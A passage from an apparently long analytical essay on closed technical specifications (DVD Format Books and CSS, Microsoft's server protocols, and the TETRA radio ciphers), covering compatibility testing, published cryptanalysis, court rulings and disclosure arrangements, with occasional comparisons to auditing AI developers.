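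NIST's *DVD-ROM Drive Compatibility Test* (2003) sets out four checks. The tester first inserts a recorded disc and sees whether it starts playing. A program then reads parts of this disc and the same parts of a factory-pressed original in a second drive, and compares them byte by byte. The program also checks for drops in reading speed, a sign that the drive has to reread the data. Finally, the tester watches about ten seconds of each chapter and tries the menus.

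A disc fails in a drive if it does not start or returns even one wrong byte. A disc that passes both checks gets a "PASSED +" if the other two checks reveal no problems and a "PASSED -" if they do. Before testing any recorded disc, the tester runs the procedure with two pressed copies and repeats the byte comparison three times to make sure the equipment itself does not cause errors.

The comparison covers only part of the disc. By default, the program reads 6,925 sectors of 2,048 bytes from each chapter, or about 14.2 MB. The main test title, a musical travel film, has 22 chapters, so the program reads about 312 MB in total, or 6.6% of a 4.7 GB disc. The results window also lists a segment called "Video Essentials", and including it would raise the share to 6.9%.

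The default test would find a single tiny flaw at a random spot on a disc about one time in fifteen. It would be much more likely to find a flaw that affected a whole region, because it sampled every chapter. A tester could choose a longer test that read six times as much, up to 40% of the disc, but a pass required only the default test.

NIST made the program available on its website, and Slattery, the NIST researcher who wrote up the test, intended it to be simple enough for "any end user". This arrangement was much more open than Panasonic's, because anyone could read the rules for passing and repeat the test if they doubted a result.

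The first round of tests covered 15 drive models and more than 40 kinds of disc, according to CDRinfo's *OSTA establishes committee with NIST and DVDA to test DVD compatibility*. OSTA's president announced that compatibility rose above 95% with high-quality discs, according to CDRinfo's *OSTA to expand scope of recent joint DVD compatibility study*. But OSTA offered the detailed results only to its members. NIST directed readers of its project page to the 2003 publication for the result, but that document contains only the test plan and blank forms.

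In 2004, NIST published a plan for a second round of testing. Slattery told a meeting of government archivists in March 2005 that 91% of the disc and drive combinations in the study had worked, compared with less than 30% in a similar test in 1999, according to Route Fifty's *NIST expert* (2005). Of the 50 failures, 38 occurred in the last tenth of the disc, near the edge. Fifty failures at a rate of 9% imply about 550 combinations. Without the 38 failures near the edge, about 98% would have worked, which matches the figure Slattery gave.

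Slattery could not fully explain the problem at the edge of the disc, but he advised leaving the last 10% empty. Nobody needed a Format Book to discover this or act on it. The best brands worked in every drive and the worst in only 80.5%. Shoppers would have found the brand names just as useful as the advice, but Slattery did not give them.

Toshiba's NDA does not explain all the secrecy around DVD test results. LaBarge and the NIST partners also held back results, though their tests did not rely on the Format Books. LaBarge was worried about small samples, and OSTA's members made many of the products under test. Publishing Part 3 would not have removed either reason for withholding results.

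### Which product was at fault

These tests could show that a certain disc failed in a certain drive, but it was harder to tell which of the two had departed from the specification. In LaBarge's test, Pioneer's own DVD-R for General discs, recorded on a Pioneer drive, played correctly in only 58% of the players. Pioneer had helped write the DVD specifications and ran a Class A laboratory, but its discs may still have violated the specifications, or the players may have. Both may also have complied, because a player that followed the book for factory-pressed discs may not have been required to read recordable ones.

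Testing many combinations helps to show whether the disc or the drive is at fault. If a disc fails in most drives and those drives read other discs, the disc is probably at fault. Slattery used this reasoning to trace most of the failures to particular pairings of recorder and blank disc, since the same blanks worked in other recorders and the same recorders worked with other blanks. But these tests compared products with each other rather than with the specification. If many drive manufacturers had bought the same faulty chip, a compliant disc would have appeared to be at fault.

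LaBarge could explain one common failure in detail because he knew the relevant rule. The DVD specification required a single-layer disc to reflect 45% to 85% of the laser's light and a dual-layer disc 18% to 30%. Rewritable discs reflected so little that some older players identified them as dual-layer. The data on the disc identified it as single-layer, so the players stopped. A public standard covered the disc's physical properties, including reflectivity, so anyone could have checked this explanation.

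No such check was possible for the navigation rules in Part 3. The NIST and *DV* tests did not need those rules, because they tested whether a drive read a disc accurately by comparing a copy with its original. They could not show whether the disc's instructions were correct, since a faulty navigation command in the original would also have been in the copy, and the two would have matched byte for byte.

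Disc makers inside the licensing system had a way to settle such disputes. Philips and Warner produced calibration discs, each with a measurement report from Philips' laboratory, so that disc makers could compare their own discs with a compliant one. High Fidelity Review noted that a company whose disc met the specification but malfunctioned in some players could now blame the player manufacturers and use that as a reason not to remaster the disc. An outsider challenging such a claim about menus or parental controls would have had to work out the rules of Part 3 from the discs and players.

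## 1999 to 2026: What outsiders found and built without the books

In October 1999 a free program called DeCSS appeared on the internet. It defeated CSS, the encryption on commercial DVDs, and let people copy the films to their computers. It is still the best-known breach of secrecy in the format's history, but it revealed almost nothing about the Format Books. According to its readme file, users could not choose a soundtrack because the program was "just a decryptor, nothing else". Anyone who wanted to know how a disc's menus, soundtracks and parental controls worked had to find out by other means, which took much longer.

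### Two secrets under two licences

CSS scrambled the picture and sound so that only licensed players could show them, but it left the IFO files, which hold most of the navigation data, unscrambled. An outsider could therefore read a disc's program chains byte by byte without breaking any encryption, but had to work out what the bytes meant without the Format Book, which explained them.

Matsushita and Toshiba presented CSS to the film studios in 1996 and at first licensed it themselves, according to the US District Court for the Southern District of New York in *Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Shawn C. Reimerdes* (2000). The DVD Copy Control Association (DVD CCA) later took over the licensing. It charged no royalty, only an administrative fee of ¥1 million (about $9,200 at the time) for each category of business.

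The secrecy rules were stricter than those for the Format Books. DVD CCA's president described them in a sworn statement, the *Reply Decl. of John J. Hoy* (2000). A licensee could initially show the confidential material to only three employees, and a violation could cost it $1 million. DVD CCA also told each company only what it needed to know. A maker of descrambling chips for players, for example, did not learn how the scrambling worked.

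A company usually needed a Format Book before it could see confidential CSS material. DVD CCA's *CSS Process-B Download Area* required applicants to give the serial number of their Format Book, and DVD CCA would not process an application until DVD FLLC confirmed that the company owned the book. Resellers, assemblers, film publishers and makers of "integrated products" did not have to give a number.

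To examine CSS officially, a cryptographer would therefore have had to buy a Format Book and sign its NDA before DVD CCA would consider an application. The cryptographer would then have had to choose a licence category, and every category the court listed was for companies that made, published or sold DVD products.

### How CSS was meant to work

A CSS key was 40 bits long, so there were 2⁴⁰ possible keys, or about 1.1 trillion. Each licensed player contained a few "player keys". Each disc had one disc key and stored 409 encrypted copies of it, one for every player key in the system. For example, a player with key 213 read copy 213 from the disc and decrypted it with that key to get the disc key (Stevenson, 1999, *Cryptanalysis of Contents Scrambling System*).

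The disc also stored a five-byte check value, which the player decrypted with the disc key it had just obtained. If the result matched that key, the player continued. Otherwise it tried its next player key.

The player then used the disc key to decrypt a title key. It mixed the title key with a few bytes from the unscrambled start of each scrambled 2,048-byte sector to get that sector's key. With this chain of keys, manufacturers could have different player keys and studios could still press a single version of each disc.

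The scrambling used two shift registers, one 17 bits long and the other 25. A shift register is a row of bits. At each step, the bits move along one place and a new bit, calculated from some of the old ones, enters at the end. The output looks random, but anyone who knows all the bits in the register at one moment can calculate everything that follows. CSS loaded two bytes of the key into the shorter register and three into the longer one, then set the one remaining bit in each to 1 so that neither could start with only zeros. It ran both registers for eight steps to get a byte from each, added the two bytes, and used the sum to scramble one byte of the film.

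### How one player's key got out

Software players were the weak point, because anyone can examine a program on their own computer. The CSS licence required software companies to disguise the keys and methods in their code. But in September 1999 Jon Johansen, a 15-year-old Norwegian, and two people he knew only by their online pseudonyms reverse-engineered a licensed player and found both. The first public version of DeCSS appeared on Johansen's website on 6 October.

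Hoy ran an experiment to find out which company's key DeCSS used. He copied a film with DeCSS, and the copy played. He then blanked out one key in the drive's memory, which belonged to Xing Technology, the maker of a DVD player for Windows. The next copy did not play. When he blanked out every key except Xing's, the copy played, so DeCSS relied on Xing's key alone.

This result suggests that the studios could have stopped DeCSS from copying new discs by leaving the Xing entry off them, although Xing's customers would then have needed an updated player with a new key. But this option lasted only about three weeks.

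### Why 40 bits gave much less than 40 bits of protection

On 25 October an anonymous contributor posted the source code of the CSS cipher to Livid, a mailing list for people who wanted to play DVDs on the free operating system Linux. Frank Stevenson, a researcher at the games company Funcom in Oslo, began analysing it. He had never read the official CSS documents and relied only on the leaked code, which others had confirmed worked with real discs.

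If a 40-bit cipher is well designed, an attacker can do no better than try all 1.1 trillion keys one after another. Stevenson found that an attacker who knew six bytes of the CSS cipher's output needed to guess only the 16 unknown bits of the shorter of its two registers, which have 65,536 possible values. For each guess, the attacker calculates the shorter register's first three bytes of output. Subtracting these from the known output gives the longer register's first three bytes, which are enough to work out everything in it. The attacker then runs both registers forward for three more bytes. If the result matches the known output, the guess was right.

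CSS added a further mixing step when it encrypted keys rather than film, but this added little protection. Someone who had both the encrypted and decrypted versions of a key could guess one byte of the cipher's output, with 256 possibilities, and calculate the other four from it. An attacker with one leaked player key could decrypt the disc key, which the disc also stored encrypted under every other player key, and then use this method to recover those player keys too. Stevenson announced this on 28 October and estimated that an ordinary PC would need 5 to 10 minutes to find all 400 or so.

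Two days later Stevenson showed that an attacker could find the disc key from the check value on the disc, without a player key.

| What the attacker has | What the attacker finds | Work required |
|---|---|---|
| Six bytes of the cipher's output | The key that produced them | 2¹⁶ guesses (65,536) |
| One player key and a disc | The other player keys | 5 to 10 minutes on a PC |
| A disc only | The disc key | 2²⁵ guesses (34 million), under 18 seconds on a PC |
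| A disc only, trying every key | The disc key | Up to 2⁴⁰ guesses (1.1 trillion) |

The figures for the check-value attack are consistent. The attacker guesses the 16 unknown bits of the shorter register and 8 bits of an intermediate value, and has to try two possibilities for one later byte, which makes 2¹⁶ × 2⁸ × 2 = 2²⁵ combinations. Stevenson's PC ran at 450 MHz, so 18 seconds allowed about 240 processor cycles for each combination, which is plausible for a few additions and table lookups. At that rate, trying all 2⁴⁰ keys would have taken about a week. Borel and Hjort's *css.c*, the source code of a free decryption library, lists Stevenson's attack among the things the program is based on.

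### Whether a review before launch would have helped

Licensees had held Matsushita and Toshiba's cipher since October 1996. After its source code became public, one person took five days to find a way around every player key, so a competent cryptographer would very likely have found the weakness before the first disc went on sale. Schneier (1999), in *DVD Encryption Broken*, wrote that the break should surprise no one, "least of all" the entertainment industry.

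A reviewer could not have fixed everything. Hoy pointed out that when the companies designed CSS, they wanted to sell players worldwide, but the United States and many other countries prohibited the export of encryption with keys longer than 40 bits. David Wagner, a cryptographer who gave evidence for the other side, thought no design could keep dedicated people from extracting films from a software player. But with a better cipher, finding a disc key would have taken around a week instead of 18 seconds on the same PC, and a leaked Xing key would not have exposed every other manufacturer's keys.

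Before launch, the companies could have replaced the cipher cheaply. By late 1999, when the weakness was published, millions of players and discs depended on the cipher, and discs with a new one would not have played in old players. Publication helped people who wanted to copy films or play them on Linux, but the discs already sold could not be fixed. An AI developer is in a better position because it can change the safeguards on a model that runs on its own computers.

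None of this shows that the review had to be public. Stevenson needed only the source code and a PC, and the companies could have given both to a few cryptographers under an NDA. This is the strongest argument the DVD case offers for confidential audits. But the reviewers would have needed permission to look for weaknesses, because the CSS licence prohibited licensees from working out how CSS operated, except as needed to test and improve their own products.

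Hoy wrote that DVD CCA "would welcome" research into DVD security, and criticised Wagner for never reporting flaws to it. Wagner could hardly have done so before October 1999 without either a licence, which had no category for research, or reverse engineering, which the software players' licences prohibited.

The industry also answered that CSS never had to defeat experts. Widescreen Review, a home-cinema magazine, reported that CSS was meant only to prevent "casual copying". The lawyer Dean Marks made a fuller case to the US Copyright Office in the *Post-hearing Submission of Time Warner Inc* (2000). In an attached paper, Marks and Bruce Turnbull, a lawyer for Matsushita, argued that neither technology nor law could protect films on its own. In their view, the encryption only had to be one part of a system in which licences controlled what manufacturers built and the law dealt with people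 who broke it.

That is a reasonable aim, but it does not justify a cipher that an expert can break in seconds. Once an expert puts the method into a program, casual copiers can use it without any skill. The studios' own expert witness used DeCSS to decrypt a shop-bought copy of *Sleepless in Seattle* in 20 to 45 minutes.

The open-source advocate Eric Raymond was among the critics who doubted that copying was the real concern. He argued that pirates could copy an encrypted disc bit for bit without decrypting it, and that CSS served to control who could make players. Marks told the Copyright Office that licensed players had to reject such copies if they were on recordable discs. That requirement addressed copies made at home, but not counterfeits pressed in factories, which did not use recordable discs. CSS probably served both purposes, since a studio that wanted to limit copying had to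 control what players could do.

### What the courts decided

DVD CCA and the film studios sued separately under different laws. In January 2000 eight studios sued Eric Corley, publisher of the hacker magazine *2600*, which had posted DeCSS on its website. They relied on section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998, which prohibits offering the public a technology designed mainly to get around a measure that "effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work.

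Corley's lawyers argued that a cipher as weak as CSS did not effectively control anything. Judge Lewis Kaplan rejected this in August 2000. He held that a measure qualified if its function was to control access, however weak it was, because otherwise the law would protect only measures that nobody could break. The District Court held that posting DeCSS violated section 1201 and prohibited Corley from posting the program or knowingly linking to it in order to spread it.

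Corley had said he included the code because journalists have to show their evidence, and that leaving it out would have been like writing about a picture without printing it. An auditor who finds a flaw has the same problem, since readers may not believe a claim they cannot test. The appeals court upheld the ruling in November 2001. Judge Jon Newman accepted that computer code is speech, but compared DeCSS to a skeleton key and held that Congress could restrict what the code did even if this also restricted what it communicated. Hamilton (2001), in *The Universal City Studios v. Reimerdes Case*, took the decision to mean that the DMCA prohibits publishing decryption code.

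DVD CCA had less success suing under California's trade secret law. On 27 December 1999 it filed a case against many defendants, including Andrew Bunner, a Linux user who had posted DeCSS. A trial court ordered them to take the program down while the case continued. In 2003 the California Supreme Court ruled that such an order did not violate free speech if trade secret law justified it, and sent the case back to the lower court to decide whether the law justified this one.

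The lower court decided that it did not. According to the California Court of Appeal's *DVD Copy Control Association Inc. v. Andrew Bunner* (2004), hundreds of websites had posted DeCSS by the time DVD CCA sued, and nothing showed that CSS was still secret when Bunner posted it. An order to stop disclosing a secret is pointless if everyone who wants it already has it. DVD CCA also argued that Johansen must have violated Xing's licence, which prohibited reverse engineering. The court found the evidence for this very thin and noted that, in California, reverse engineering alone is not an improper way to learn a trade secret. It ruled only on the temporary order, and DVD CCA had already tried to drop the case, so no court in that case finally decided whether CSS had remained a trade secret.

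Johansen, meanwhile, faced prosecution in Norway, where judges ruled that his actions were legal, according to CDRinfo's *DVD Copy Protection*.

Trade secret law therefore became much less useful to the industry once the secret was public, but section 1201 still prohibited people in the United States from distributing DeCSS. None of these cases concerned the Format Books. The studios and DVD CCA were defending the encryption, and describing the layout of an IFO file gave nobody a way to decrypt a film.

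### Why the exceptions for research did not apply

Section 1201 contains exceptions that could matter to anyone who tests products without permission. Corley's lawyers invoked three of them, and AI researchers sought a new exception in the rulemaking that ended in 2024.

Section 1201(f) allows people to get around protection measures so that a program they have written can work with other programs. They can share what they learn, but only for this purpose. Corley's lawyers argued that this exception applied because Linux users needed DeCSS to play DVDs. Judge Kaplan disagreed. He held that only the person who did the reverse engineering could share the results, and Corley had taken DeCSS from someone else's website. Corley had also offered it to everyone, not only to people writing a Linux player. Kaplan thought that even Johansen would have failed the test, because DeCSS ran on Windows and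 Johansen knew that people could use it to copy films.

Johansen explained that Linux could not yet read the file system on DVDs, so he had to decrypt a film in Windows before he could play it in Linux. The exception required that playing films in Linux be the only purpose, and Kaplan did not believe it was.

Section 1201(g) protects encryption research. The researcher must have obtained the encrypted work lawfully, must need to break the encryption for the research, and must have made a good-faith effort to get permission first. The court also considers whether the researcher works or studies in the field, shared the results in a way that advanced knowledge rather than made copying easier, and told the copyright owner about them. Corley met none of the conditions that Kaplan discussed. He was not doing encryption research, had not asked for permission, and had made the program public.

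Section 1201(j) covers security testing only of a computer, system or network, and only with the owner's authorisation. Kaplan found that DeCSS had nothing to do with testing computers and that Corley had no authorisation.

Eight cryptographers and security experts, including Bellovin, Blaze, Schneier, Stevenson and Wagner, argued to the appeals court in *Brief of Amici Curiae* that the research exception, as Kaplan read it, covered "virtually no one". They wrote that cryptographers explain and test their ideas in working code, and that a researcher could not know in advance whether a court would treat that code as a research result or as a tool for breaking encryption.

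Their warning went beyond what the case decided. Corley was easy to exclude from an exception for researchers, and the ruling did not decide how the exception would have applied to Stevenson, who did original analysis and explained it in detail. But Stevenson had also published source code for the attacks, apparently without trying to ask DVD CCA first. An American researcher planning to do the same in 2001 would have had good reason to consult a lawyer.

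### How programmers reconstructed the format

Breaking CSS gave Linux users access to the video, but a proper player also had to handle menus, chapters and program chains. Free-software programmers divided the work among several libraries that other programs can build on. The libdvdread library reads the IFO files and converts them into a form that programs can use, libdvdnav emulates the simple computer that Part 3 defined and works out what to play next, and libdvdcss decrypts the video.

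A separate program, DVDAuthor, does the reverse, turning MPEG-2 video and a description of the menus and chapters into the VOB and IFO files for a disc that ordinary players can use. It soon filled the early 2002 gap in free authoring software, so the closed book may have delayed such software but did not prevent it.

Programmers can reconstruct a file format by comparing many examples. If two discs differ in a known way, such as the number of chapters, the bytes that differ between their IFO files probably record it. A programmer can then test this guess by writing code and running it on other discs. Discs suit this method because they are cheap and numerous, and a wrong guess often produces an obvious failure.

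The method left gaps, however. In July 2025 Borden asked on the libdvdnav mailing list which parts of the libraries were still guesses. Two days later, Borden's *DVD Format Books* (2025) reported that the source code of libdvdread still contained many parameters labelled "unknown". The software could play ordinary commercial DVDs, but these gaps remained more than 25 years after DeCSS.

A player can often skip a field that its programmers do not understand and still play the film, but testing a disc for conformance requires knowing what the field should contain. So the success of free players does not show that outsiders could also have audited discs against Part 3.

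Outsiders took much longer to support less popular parts of the format. DVD-Audio had its own Format Book and used different encryption. In *libdvdnav/read 7 & libdvdcss 1.5 releases* (2025), Jean-Baptiste Kempf announced that the free libraries could now read and decrypt DVD-Audio discs, mostly thanks to a student, Saifelden Ismail. The libraries did not yet handle the discs' still images or fully support discs that combined DVD-Audio with DVD-Video. Companies released only a few hundred DVD-Audio titles and few people needed the software, so secrecy was probably not the main reason for the wait.

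DVD-VR is a better test of the harm secrecy did. Home DVD recorders used this format to store television programmes and camcorder footage, and it let people cut out advertisements and rearrange recordings. Millions of these discs exist, and both they and the recorders are wearing out. Kempf announced in *libdvdread 7.1 & libdvdcss 1.6* (2026) that the free libraries could finally read the discs and handle the encryption that recorders applied to nearly all Japanese digital television. The release also added the missing support for DVD-Audio still images.

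Nobody had openly published a DVD-VR specification, so the developers compared the relevant patents with real discs. They named some variables in the code after the patents. Outsiders used the companies' patent disclosures to work out details that the NDA had protected.

The 2026 release also fixed mistakes in the previous one. The library had treated every VOB file as if it used CSS, although some on DVD-Audio discs use a different encryption scheme, and it had misread a byte that controls copying. The developers found such errors only when they tested the software on more discs. Full specifications would probably have prevented both mistakes.

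Kempf also mentions that some recorders had faulty software and wrote malformed data, and that others lost power in the middle of a recording. A programmer can make a player tolerate these discs. But the problem matters more for auditing, because someone who infers the rules from the discs alone may mistake a common fault for a rule.

### What the format's success proves

DVD sold very well. By August 2000 studios had released more than 4,000 films on DVD in the United States, and over five million American households owned a player. DVD provided about 35% of Warner Brothers' worldwide revenue from home video.

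DVD CCA was wrong when it told the California courts that the piracy made possible by DeCSS was "fatal to the DVD video format". CSS stopped being secret when the format was less than three years old in the United States, and most of DVD's growth came afterwards. The format evidently did not need continued secrecy to succeed, although the studios may have lost some sales to copying. In 2000 the studios had no direct evidence of anyone decrypting a film with DeCSS and sending it over the internet, but their expert did trade *Sleepless in Seattle* for *The Matrix* with a stranger from a chat room, which took about six hours.

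Secrecy may have mattered more at the beginning. Marks wrote that CSS gave the studios enough protection to release their films on DVD, and a player without films would have been hard to sell. If so, CSS was most valuable because it reassured the studios in 1996 and 1997, even though it was weaker than they probably realised. An independent review might have delayed the launch, but the studios would also have learned how strong the protection was.

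Outsiders obtained CSS, but they never obtained the complete text of the Format Books. The books stayed closed throughout DVD's best years, which shows that a product can succeed with a closed specification, but not that closing it helped. The parts that Ecma published did not hold the format back, and free players and authoring tools gave people more reasons to buy discs. Sales also depend mostly on films, prices and picture quality, so they would have been poor evidence of a fault in the parental controls that buyers rarely noticed.

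### Who can read the books now

DVD FLLC told licensees in February 2024 that it was preparing a scheme to let them make DVD products without a licence from 1 January 2025. In October it said it would notify current licensees of the scheme. The last licence expired on 31 December 2024, and DVD FLLC stopped trading the same day.

cubicibo (2025), a contributor to the video forum Doom9, reproduced the company's final notice. DVD FLLC would dissolve on 31 January 2025 and give the Format Books to Japan's National Diet Library as "technology assets". The DVD Forum dissolved on the same date. cubicibo worried that nothing now protected buyers from non-compliant players and discs. That protection had come mainly from the licence and logo, however, and not from the secrecy of the books.

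The National Diet Library now lists the DVD-Video Format Book in its public catalogue. The record is for *Video specifications Version 1.14*, a single paper volume in English, dated October 2005, with the call number M361-D118. The library also has the DVD-Audio book, *Audio specifications Version 1.21*, from 2004.

Anyone aged 18 or over can use the National Diet Library, according to its *Who May Use the Library*, but readers must register before requesting items from the closed stacks. The published conditions do not include an NDA or a fee for reading, so a visitor to Tokyo can read a document for free that cost $5,000 in 2000.

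Copying is more restricted. Staff at the National Diet Library make all the copies, and each person may have one copy, for research or study, of part of a work still in copyright. In principle, that part can be up to half of the text, unless the copyright holder permits more. People can also order copies by post or as a PDF. According to a notice from the library's Tatematsu, the PDF service requires full registration, and its price includes compensation for the copyright holder. Readers cannot order the complete book this way without the copyright holder's permission, and the library's rules do not allow them to put a scan online.

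Copyright does not cover the facts in the book, so a reader can take notes and publish what a field means. Borden suggested that someone in Tokyo spend a few afternoons in the library to fill the gaps in libdvdread. Kempf's 2026 announcement does not mention anyone doing so. A consumer magazine could now also check fifty discs against Part 3 and quote each rule a disc broke, but the licensing body that could have acted on the results has closed.

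## 2004 to 2025: Two other closed specifications, Microsoft's server protocols and the TETRA radio ciphers

Microsoft also had a closed specification that free-software programmers wanted, and a regulator eventually forced the company to share it. The specification covered the protocols, or rules for exchanging messages, that Windows "work group" servers use to communicate with other computers. These servers store an office's shared files, run its printers and check who may log in. Samba, a free program, let a computer without Windows do the same job. Its programmers had worked out many of the protocols without Microsoft's documentation.

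Sun Microsystems asked Microsoft for the documentation in September 1998. Microsoft refused, and in December Sun complained to the European Commission, which enforces EU competition law. Samba's creator, Tridgell, recounts in *Freeing up the Windows workgroup protocols* (2007) that Microsoft pointed to Samba as proof that competitors could manage without documentation. At a hearing in November 2003, another Samba developer, Jeremy Allison, explained how the lack of documentation was holding the project back. The free DVD players also work despite their gaps, and they could be mistaken for proof that developers don't need documentation.

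### A trustee to check confidential documents

In March 2004 the European Commission ruled that Microsoft had abused its dominant position and fined it €497 million. It also ordered the company to disclose "the complete and accurate specifications for all the Protocols" that its servers used. Microsoft did not have to publish the specifications, and it could charge competitors a reasonable fee and make them sign a non-disclosure agreement.

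In 2005 the Commission appointed a trustee, the computer scientist Neil Barrett, to judge whether the documentation was good enough. He hired two technical advisers, and Microsoft had to pay for his services, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *EC Eases Scrutiny in 2004 Microsoft Antitrust Case* (2009). The Commission had chosen him from a list of experts that Microsoft suggested.

Barrett therefore had some of the same ties to the company he was checking as the DVD laboratories had to the manufacturers who paid them. But he reported to the Commission, and Microsoft could not switch to a more lenient trustee. Tridgell writes that Microsoft announced several times that it had complied, and that the Commission disagreed based on Barrett's evaluation. In July 2006 the Commission fined Microsoft another €280.5 million because the documentation was still incomplete and inaccurate.

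Microsoft and the Commission also argued about price. Microsoft at first wanted 2.98% of a licensee's product revenue for the information without any patents, or €298,000 a year from a company with €10 million in annual sales. The Commission thought that most of this information contained too little innovation to justify the price. In October 2007, a month after losing its appeal against the 2004 decision, Microsoft accepted a single payment of €10,000.

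Patents were still licensed separately, as they had been for DVD. A licensee could add them for 0.4% of its sales. *EU tells open source to start paying MS patent tax*, by the campaign group FFII (2007), attacked this royalty as a danger to open-source businesses. In February 2008 the Commission fined Microsoft €899 million for the prices it had charged before the settlement. The EU's General Court upheld that decision in 2012 but cut the fine to €860 million, because the Commission had earlier let Microsoft restrict open-source distribution while its first appeal was pending.

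In that first appeal, the court upheld the order to disclose but annulled the article that provided for the trustee, as the legal scholar Ashwin van Rooijen reported. The Commission had no power to delegate its investigative powers to an outsider and make Microsoft pay. Barrett was still acting as trustee that autumn, and the Commission gave up full-time monitoring only in 2009. A regulator that wants to send outside experts into a company needs clear legal authority, which the EU's later law on AI expressly provides.

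The Microsoft case shows that a regulator can compel disclosure and have an expert check it without making the documents public. However, more than nine years passed between Sun's request and Samba's developers gaining access, and an AI developer would replace its models many times in that period.

### How Samba's developers could sign an NDA and still publish their code

The contract that Microsoft posted in October 2007 dismayed Samba's developers. Barrett put Tridgell in touch with the head of Microsoft's protocol licensing team, and the two sides made about 50 changes over eight drafts. The Software Freedom Law Center created a non-profit organisation, the Protocol Freedom Information Foundation (PFIF), to sign the agreement. Samba (2007) announced that PFIF had signed it on 20 December. PFIF paid the €10,000 once, and free-software developers could then apply to become its subcontractors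 and read the documents under an NDA.

*The PFIF Agreement* (Tridgell, 2007) explains how the developers reconciled secrecy with free software. They could not share the documents, but they could publish any code they wrote from them, including explanatory comments. Microsoft acknowledged that the code would resemble the documents in places and agreed not to treat this as copyright infringement. The terms differed from Toshiba's DVD licence in several other ways.

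| | Toshiba's DVD licence, 2000 | Microsoft's agreement with PFIF, 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Fee | $10,000 for each book and product category | €10,000 once, for all the protocols |
| Publishing code written from the documents | A breach of confidentiality | Allowed |
| Faults in the documents | No warranty | A procedure for errors, and penalties for incomplete documents |
| Documents after the licence ends | Return or destroy | Keep |
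| Duty of confidentiality | No stated end | Ends three months after a developer gives up access |

Tridgell insisted on the three-month limit because employers often ask programmers which NDAs they have signed. An auditor who works for several AI developers in turn would have the same worry. Another change let licensees discuss the protocols with each other, on a mailing list that Microsoft had to set up and at joint testing events. Tridgell writes that earlier NDAs had discouraged such cooperation, and that companies that had once tested their products together had largely stopped.

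The DVD companies could have offered similar terms. A free authoring program written from the Format Book would still have needed to produce discs that played, and the licence could have required this. But publishing the code would have revealed much of Part 3, just as Samba's code and comments revealed much about Microsoft's protocols. Microsoft soon gave up the secrecy. The Samba developer Andrew Bartlett told a conference that by May 2008 everyone could read the documents, which the EU decision had not required.

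The agreement is a better precedent for programmers' access than for auditors'. It was meant to help people build compatible software, and Tridgell mentions no right to examine Windows for faults and quote the documents in a public report. Barrett, who did the auditing, could judge the documents by whether a competent programmer could use them, but AI auditors have no equally simple test of whether a model is safe.

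### Who could see the TETRA ciphers

TETRA is a radio standard that police forces, other emergency services and armies use in more than 100 countries. Operators of railways, pipelines and electricity grids also use it to send commands to equipment. The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) issued the standard in 1995 and made most of it public, but kept secret the four ciphers that protect the radio signal, named TEA1 to TEA4. TEA1 was for general use, TEA2 for European emergency services, and TEA3 for approved emergency services elsewhere.

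ETSI restricted access more tightly than the DVD companies, which sold the Format Books to anyone who would pay and sign. Under ETSI's *Rules for the management of the TETRA standard encryption algorithms* (2023), an applicant for TEA1 had to be a "bona fide" designer or manufacturer of TETRA equipment, components or test simulators. Anyone else, such as a university, needed "exceptional reasons". Successful applicants signed a confidentiality undertaking and paid a fee to cover distribution.

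ETSI gave sample inputs and outputs for the TEA1 cipher to anyone who asked. An engineer could use these to check that a product ran TEA1 correctly, much as a DVD laboratory checked a player against the Format Book. But a conformance test will not reveal a weakness in the cipher itself, because a product that runs a weak cipher correctly still passes.

### What Midnight Blue found

Three researchers at the Dutch security firm Midnight Blue obtained the ciphers without ETSI's approval by extracting them from a Motorola radio. They started in January 2021 and contacted the Dutch government's cybersecurity centre that December. In July 2023 Midnight Blue announced five vulnerabilities, two of them critical. The firm had waited more than a year and a half to give manufacturers and users time to prepare, and it did not release code for the attacks.

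The TEA1 finding is the most relevant to secrecy. The cipher takes an 80-bit key, but one of its steps reduces this to 32 bits, so an attacker has to try about 4.3 billion possibilities instead of 1.2 trillion trillion. In Zero Day's *Interview with the ETSI Standards Organization That Created TETRA "Backdoor"*, Brian Murgatroyd, who chaired ETSI's TETRA committee, said the researchers needed about a minute with a powerful graphics card. At the same speed, trying every 80-bit key would take more than 500 million years. TEA1's reduced key is shorter than the nominal 40-bit key of CSS, the weak encryption on DVDs.

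Philips Crypto, a Dutch company, developed TEA1 for ETSI in 1996 and 1997, according to the Crypto Museum. Members of ETSI's group of cryptographers evaluated it. The shortened key was in the specification and clearly visible in the code, and an ETSI spokeswoman told Zero Day that manufacturers knew about it and could have advised their customers. The approved parties could therefore all see the weakness, but the public did not hear of it for about 26 years.

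Meijer, Bokslag and Wetzels argue in *All cops are broadcasting* (2023) that the NDAs kept users and the companies installing their systems uninformed, while hostile states probably had the specification anyway. Nobody has shown that an attacker used the weakness, but recording and decrypting radio signals leaves no trace, so the lack of evidence is only a weak reason to think it never happened.

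Secrecy does not explain all five vulnerabilities. Murgatroyd pointed out that the others were in the protocol, which ETSI had published. Meijer and colleagues agree that outsiders could have found one of the most serious without seeing the ciphers, and suspect that the secrecy of TETRA's security discouraged researchers from looking. If so, withholding one part of a system can also reduce scrutiny of the public parts.

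### ETSI's reply and its decision to publish

In a statement on the day of the announcement, ETSI (2023) rejected the word "backdoor". It had designed the ciphers to comply with export controls, which limited their strength. Murgatroyd said ETSI would have preferred a stronger key, and assumed that 32 bits had been secure enough 25 years earlier. Midnight Blue responded by running the attack on a consumer laptop from 1998.

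Export controls can explain why TEA1 was weak, but not why buyers were not told. When Zero Day asked about this, Murgatroyd replied that the algorithms were private and "only available under NDA". ETSI also noted in its statement that the researchers had found no weaknesses in TEA2 and TEA3, so a secret cipher is not necessarily weak. The researchers did find an odd component in TEA3, which British government cryptographers told Murgatroyd was harmless, without giving details. Gregor Leander, a cryptographer at Ruhr University Bochum, then examined the component and could see no way to exploit it either, which gave users an assessment that did not depend on a government's word.

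ETSI had already designed three replacement ciphers, and in the interview Murgatroyd said they were secret too, on the "strong recommendation" of governments. Security experts, customers and some of ETSI's members objected, according to Zero Day's *European Standards Body Votes to Release Secret Algorithms*. In October 2023 the committee agreed to publish all seven ciphers. ETSI (2023) explained, as its critics had argued, that public scrutiny lets people find and fix flaws before a cipher is widely used.

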